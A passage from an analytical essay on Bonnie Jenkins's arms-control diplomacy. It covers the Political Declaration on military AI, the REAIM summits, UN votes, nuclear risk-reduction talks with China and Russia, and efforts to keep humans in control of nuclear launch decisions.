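The charge that the declaration would displace a treaty has held up less well, since endorsing American norms evidently hasn't turned governments against one. Austria endorsed the declaration and agreed to chair one of its working groups. It also tabled the 2025 UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots. That resolution called on the convention's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and the General Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the states that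 withheld support. Of the 45 states that had endorsed the declaration alongside the United States in November 2023, none voted against the resolution and only Türkiye abstained.

The consensus rule has been a larger obstacle. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a treaty by 2026. That November, the convention's review conference ended without agreement to negotiate one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document. Members promised only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving open whether it would be binding. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Russia never endorsed the declaration, so the declaration can hardly explain its refusal. But the declaration may have made it easier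 for Washington to oppose a treaty by giving it an alternative to offer, much as it had done over weapons in space.

A better argument for Jenkins's approach than the one about timing is that the declaration covers systems that suggest targets to a person. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that American forces used one such system, Maven, to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. A treaty limited to weapons that attack without human approval would probably not cover it. The declaration's measure on automation bias addresses the danger that an officer under time pressure approves a long list of suggestions without really checking them. Governments could write a treaty that covers such systems too, but the talks in Geneva have been about autonomous weapons.

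### Seoul, New York and A Coruña

The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States, but China no longer gave its support, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Carnegie Council (2024) notes that the blueprint's principles apply to every military use of AI, including logistics, intelligence and decision-making. Jenkins had wanted this broad scope in The Hague.

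The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024, and the United States voted for it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against a similar resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee on 6 November 2025, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The committee approved it by 166 votes to 5, and the full Assembly by 167 to 5. The United States also opposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, as did Britain and France, and the Assembly passed it by 118 to 9.

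The resolution on military AI was mild, and its main practical result was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States objected that the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over AI and over American forces. It called any attempt to decide the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty", but said it welcomed engagement with other countries on military AI outside the UN.

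The third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, tested that offer. It was held outside the UN, and its document, Pathways to Action, was not legally binding, but the United States still declined to sign, as did China. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made governments wary of joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to be the ones held back.

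Much of REAIM (2026) would have been familiar to Jenkins. Its twenty principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, robust testing, and training for operators. It also begins with the benefits of military AI and then covers the risks, an approach consistent with "responsible speed".

More than 35 states eventually endorsed the declaration. RSIS counted 40 endorsements by late February, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. Thirty-four of these were among the 45 states that had joined the United States in November 2023, and the other 11 include Pakistan, Kenya and Ukraine. So most of the governments that had backed Jenkins's declaration were willing to endorse similar practices without American leadership. But the total is well below Seoul's, and the summit closed without an announcement of a fourth summit. The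 governments in A Coruña also did not adopt the Global Commission's proposal for a permanent forum, which might have kept the process going between summits.

It is unclear whether the United States still supports the Political Declaration. The explanation of vote doesn't mention it, and neither does the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered ten days before the committee voted. American diplomats call their country the "gold standard" for responsible military AI in both, and in the explanation they cite the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles, the policies from which Jenkins's department had drawn the declaration. But the United States did not join the agreement in A Coruña or attend the Geneva meeting in June 2026. Washington says it still follows such practices at home, but it seems to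 have stopped asking other countries to adopt them.

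## Risk-reduction talks with China and Russia

China and Russia stayed out of the Political Declaration and voted against the satellite resolution. Jenkins also wanted regular talks with them about nuclear weapons, which was a more basic goal. She asked different things of each from the start. According to Exchange Monitor's *In First In-Person Appearance, Jenkins Lays Out State's Aims* (2021), she wanted new agreements to cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons, but to "pursue new risk reduction measures" with China.

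### Talks before limits

Jenkins said of China at Harvard in May 2022, "We're not pushing for arms control," according to the Harvard Gazette's *Moves by Russia, China, North Korea rekindle nuclear concerns*. She wanted conversations that would help both sides "avoid miscalculations". She was using "arms control" in the narrow sense of limits on weapons, whereas the definition in her later essay would include such conversations. China had recently built hundreds of missile silos, and American diplomats were struggling to get its officials to discuss even routine matters such as crisis management. Washington had decades of experience negotiating with Moscow about nuclear weapons while disagreeing about much else, but no such experience with Beijing.

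At Aspen in July 2023, Jenkins again said that talks with China need not be about arms control. She wanted to hear why China was building more weapons, since guessing at its motives could lead to a miscalculation. Esper said on the same panel that the Trump administration had known how China was expanding its forces but not why. He saw merit in bringing China into New START, because the treaty's reporting and inspections would have shown Washington more of China's arsenal. Jenkins replied that the Biden administration had extended the treaty without China because it saw how hard it would be to include China, according to the Aspen Security Forum transcript.

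The difference in arsenal sizes helps explain the difficulty. In her May 2024 testimony, Jenkins cited a Pentagon estimate that China had more than 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. Kuramitsu (2023), in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, put the American arsenal at roughly 3,800 and the Russian one at 4,500. A treaty with equal limits for all three would let China keep building for years, while a freeze at current numbers would leave China with far fewer warheads than the other two. A hotline avoids the question of limits because it works whatever the ratio of warheads, but it does not slow the buildup.

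### One crisis, three measures

In the testimony, Jenkins said the United States wanted three measures from the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty: crisis communications channels, advance notice of ballistic missile launches, and a commitment to keep a "human in the loop" for the command and use of nuclear weapons.

Suppose Chinese and American warships are in a standoff near Taiwan, and China carries out a missile test it planned months earlier. An American satellite detects the heat of the missile's engines. If China has sent a launch notification, the officers on duty already know the launch area, the time and where the missile should come down, and they can check whether the flight matches. Otherwise, they have to work out in a few minutes whether it is a test or an attack.

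If China gives notice of a missile test and the missile then veers towards an American base, the notification no longer reassures anyone. Over a crisis channel, a Chinese officer can explain that the test has failed, and an American officer can explain that bombers are leaving the base for their own safety. This works only if someone with authority answers and the other side believes what it hears.

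Meanwhile, an American computer program classifies the stray missile as the beginning of a nuclear attack and recommends retaliation. Under the human-control commitment, the program can't launch anything. A person has to judge the warning and may doubt that China would start a nuclear war with one missile.

The first two measures would be fairly easy to check. Satellites would show a launch that China had not announced, and either side can test a hotline by calling. Human control is much harder to check, because a rival can't see whether a person or a machine makes the decision inside a command bunker.

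### Russia and the end of New START

The United States broke off its regular nuclear talks with Russia in 2022. In July, Jenkins told reporters that the United States "did unfortunately have to suspend" the strategic stability talks because Russia had invaded Ukraine, according to the US State Department's *Online Press Briefing with Ambassador Bonnie Denise Jenkins* (2022). Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023.

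Later that year the United States tried to separate nuclear talks from the war. In September it sent Russia a diplomatic note suggesting what might follow New START. Mallory Stewart, who ran the arms control bureau under Jenkins, told Kimball and Giacomo (2024), in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, that Russia rejected the note three months later and tied its refusal to American support for Ukraine. Jenkins told the Senate that Russia was still setting the same condition, and she accused it of holding arms control "hostage".

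Those are American accounts of Russia's reasons, but they are easy to believe because Washington had also linked the talks to the war when it suspended them over the invasion. Arming a country under attack is not comparable to attacking it, but both governments had at some point withheld nuclear talks, which made it harder for Jenkins to argue that the talks should continue regardless of other events.

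The two governments still met in the P5, where expert talks continued in 2024 with Russia as chair. Stewart called this a good sign but wanted "more substantive results". She said American intelligence believed Russia had stayed within New START's limits through 2023, although the United States was less confident of this without inspections. She feared that once the treaty expired there would be "no guardrails in place".

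Jenkins had told senators that the government must prepare for "a potential world without strategic nuclear arms control". That became reality on 5 February 2026, when New START expired without a successor. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, called the expiry a major setback, according to News On AIR's *Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri stresses India’s commitment to responsible use* (2026). In September, Kimball described American, Russian and Chinese efforts to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

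### One meeting with China

Jenkins had been asking for talks with China since at least January 2022, when she told The Japan Times (2022) that Washington was seeking them both directly and through the P5. On 6 November 2023, Stewart met Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, in Washington. It was the two governments' first such meeting in nearly five years.

*China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that the Americans proposed launch notifications, a crisis hotline and measures to avoid dangerous incidents in space. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023), describes the exchange as "in-depth, candid and constructive" but does not mention those proposals. A senior American official told Reuters, "I wouldn't say we learned anything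 new from them".

Nine days later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to continue consultations on arms control. Yet in May 2024 Jenkins told the Senate that China had declined a second meeting and had not responded substantively to the American suggestions. In April Stewart had told Kimball and Giacomo that launch notifications were a minimal step and that China already had a similar agreement with Russia. China evidently didn't object to the measure itself.

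China gave its official reason on 17 July 2024, when its foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the talks (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). He said the United States was fully responsible. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages that Washington had approved since the November meeting, together worth a little over $1 billion. The State Department replied that mixing the two subjects "undermines strategic stability".

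Taiwan is probably only part of the explanation, because Chinese officials also objected to risk reduction as the Americans understood it. Twelve days after Lin spoke, Shen (2024), China's disarmament ambassador in Geneva, argued in *Remarks by Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Side Event “Nuclear Risk Reduction”* that "preventing crises should take precedence over managing crises". He accused unnamed countries of provoking confrontation and then calling for "guardrails", and of using risk reduction to avoid their duty to disarm. In his view, cooperation should grow in step with trust, and the states with the largest arsenals should cut them first.

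The main disagreement was whether trust had to come before the measures. Jenkins wanted a hotline because the two governments distrusted each other, and on this point she has the better case, since governments that trust each other rarely need one. But the Chinese complaint about guardrails has some merit. If a hotline makes close encounters between warships safer, the United States can accept more of them near China's coast, and China may prefer to keep the risk of an accident to discourage American captains.

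China made its own proposal in February 2024, when Sun Xiaobo called on the nuclear-weapon states to promise each other, by treaty or political statement, that none would use nuclear weapons first (Sun, 2024, *Remarks by Director-General Mr. SUN Xiaobo at the High-Level Segment*). According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, Jenkins told senators that "this was really the first time we had heard that" from China and that government agencies would have to think about it. She also wondered how the promise fitted with China's buildup. Stewart added that China seemed to be preparing to launch on warning of an attack, though it had said in 2019 that it didn't need that ability.

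Those were good questions, but they didn't answer the proposal. By mid-2024 each government had made an offer that the other had not taken up, and Jenkins's complaint covered only one of these offers. She had a reason to prefer her own list, because every announced launch shows that a notification agreement is working, whereas a no-first-use promise is really tested only in a war. But her proposal on human control has the same weakness as the no-first-use promise.

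### Human control of nuclear weapons

In July 2022, the P3 (the United States, Britain and France) promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They did so in a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025).

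The word "informing" makes the promise much broader. A president who learns of an attack from a warning system relies on whatever sorted the satellite and radar data. If software did all the sorting, a human would still give the order but would know only what the software reported. The P3 wording calls for people to take part in the critical steps before the order too, but it doesn't specify how closely they must check the software's work.

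Sanger, the moderator at Aspen, raised the related distinction between a human "in the loop", who must approve a system's action, and a human "on the loop", who can stop a system that otherwise acts on its own. Esper accepted a human on the loop for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, but he wanted a human in the loop for nuclear weapons. He also thought AI could identify an enemy's preparations and speed up American decisions.

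Sanger then asked Jenkins about decision time, saying that even with a human in the loop, a leader might have to decide faster because the adversary was using AI. She answered that the United States should keep raising nuclear decision-making with other countries, and cited a June speech in which Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had suggested discussing it among the five nuclear powers. She did not say how governments might solve the problem.

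She could have cited another part of the P3 paper, which promises procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. AI could help by speeding up analysis. If software cuts the analysis of a warning from ten minutes to two, a president gains eight minutes to think, unless the armed forces plan on an answer eight minutes sooner. But AI can also reduce the time available without any role in the launch decision. Su and colleagues warn that it could help conventional missiles find and destroy mobile nuclear launchers. A government that expects to lose its launchers has a reason to fire early, even with a human fully in charge, so the human-control commitment offers little protection against this danger.

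### The missing clause

The Political Declaration of February 2023 contained the P3 promise almost word for word, addressed to all states. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists it directly after the practice on legal reviews. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* calls it a "cardinal proposal".

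Jenkins was still arguing for the principle in September of that year. She told VOA that countries should adopt it "even if they don't have nuclear weapons", because "just the norm is important". A promise by Malawi or Singapore would not change any launch procedure, but it might isolate a nuclear power that refused to make the same promise, much as the UN vote on satellite tests had left Russia and China in a small minority.

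The State Department dropped the clause on nuclear weapons from the November version. The full text, in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), does not mention them. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) quotes Jenkins's explanation from 13 November. She said many governments had welcomed the statement, but consultations had shown that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". The State Department removed it "so that it did not become a stumbling block for States to endorse".

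She did not name the governments that had hesitated or give their objections. Breaking Defense took the episode as a sign that agreement is hard to reach even on what one former official called "the lowest-hanging fruit". It is also possible that some governments agreed machines should never launch nuclear weapons but, because they want those weapons abolished, would not sign a text that seemed to accept launches by humans. The State Department gave up the clause to gain signatures, only weeks after Jenkins had explained why wide support for it mattered. In March 2024, CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* urged Washington to seek agreement on the nuclear norms it had removed.

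The wording appeared again that September in the Blueprint for Action from the REAIM summit in Seoul. Officials there agreed that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Pakistan joined the P3 in endorsing the text. About as many governments accepted the clause in Seoul as had endorsed the declaration without it, so either the extra ten months of discussion had helped or the clause had been less of an obstacle than the State Department feared.

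### From Lima to Shenzhen

China was willing to discuss AI while it refused to discuss missiles. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI risks. American and Chinese officials met for these talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the day before Jenkins told the Senate that China had declined another arms control meeting. Before the talks, an American spokesperson would not confirm that nuclear command would be a priority. Liang and Kuramitsu report that in Geneva the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American limits on chip exports.

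Six months later, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi "stressed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues quote the Chinese foreign ministry's account, so the wording does not depend on an American account of what Xi said. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes this commitment as the first such agreement between the two powers, after months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks.

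The Lima statement is narrower than the P3 promise because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform that decision. A government could let software alone run its warning system and still comply. Jenkins had asked China for a commitment of this kind, and the statement came in her last weeks in office, but this doesn't show that her requests persuaded Xi.

Governments have since been more willing to state the principle than to let the UN develop it. In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted its resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, but Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every state with nuclear weapons opposed it or abstained. In February 2026, Misri said that India's nuclear decisions would remain under human control.

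After a summit in September 2026, the Trump administration announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles the crisis line that Jenkins had sought, but it came nearly two years after she left office and covers AI rather than missile launches.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", the word Shen had mocked in 2024, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would go well beyond Lima because it would also cover conventional weapons. But according to Voice of America's *US,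 China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement.
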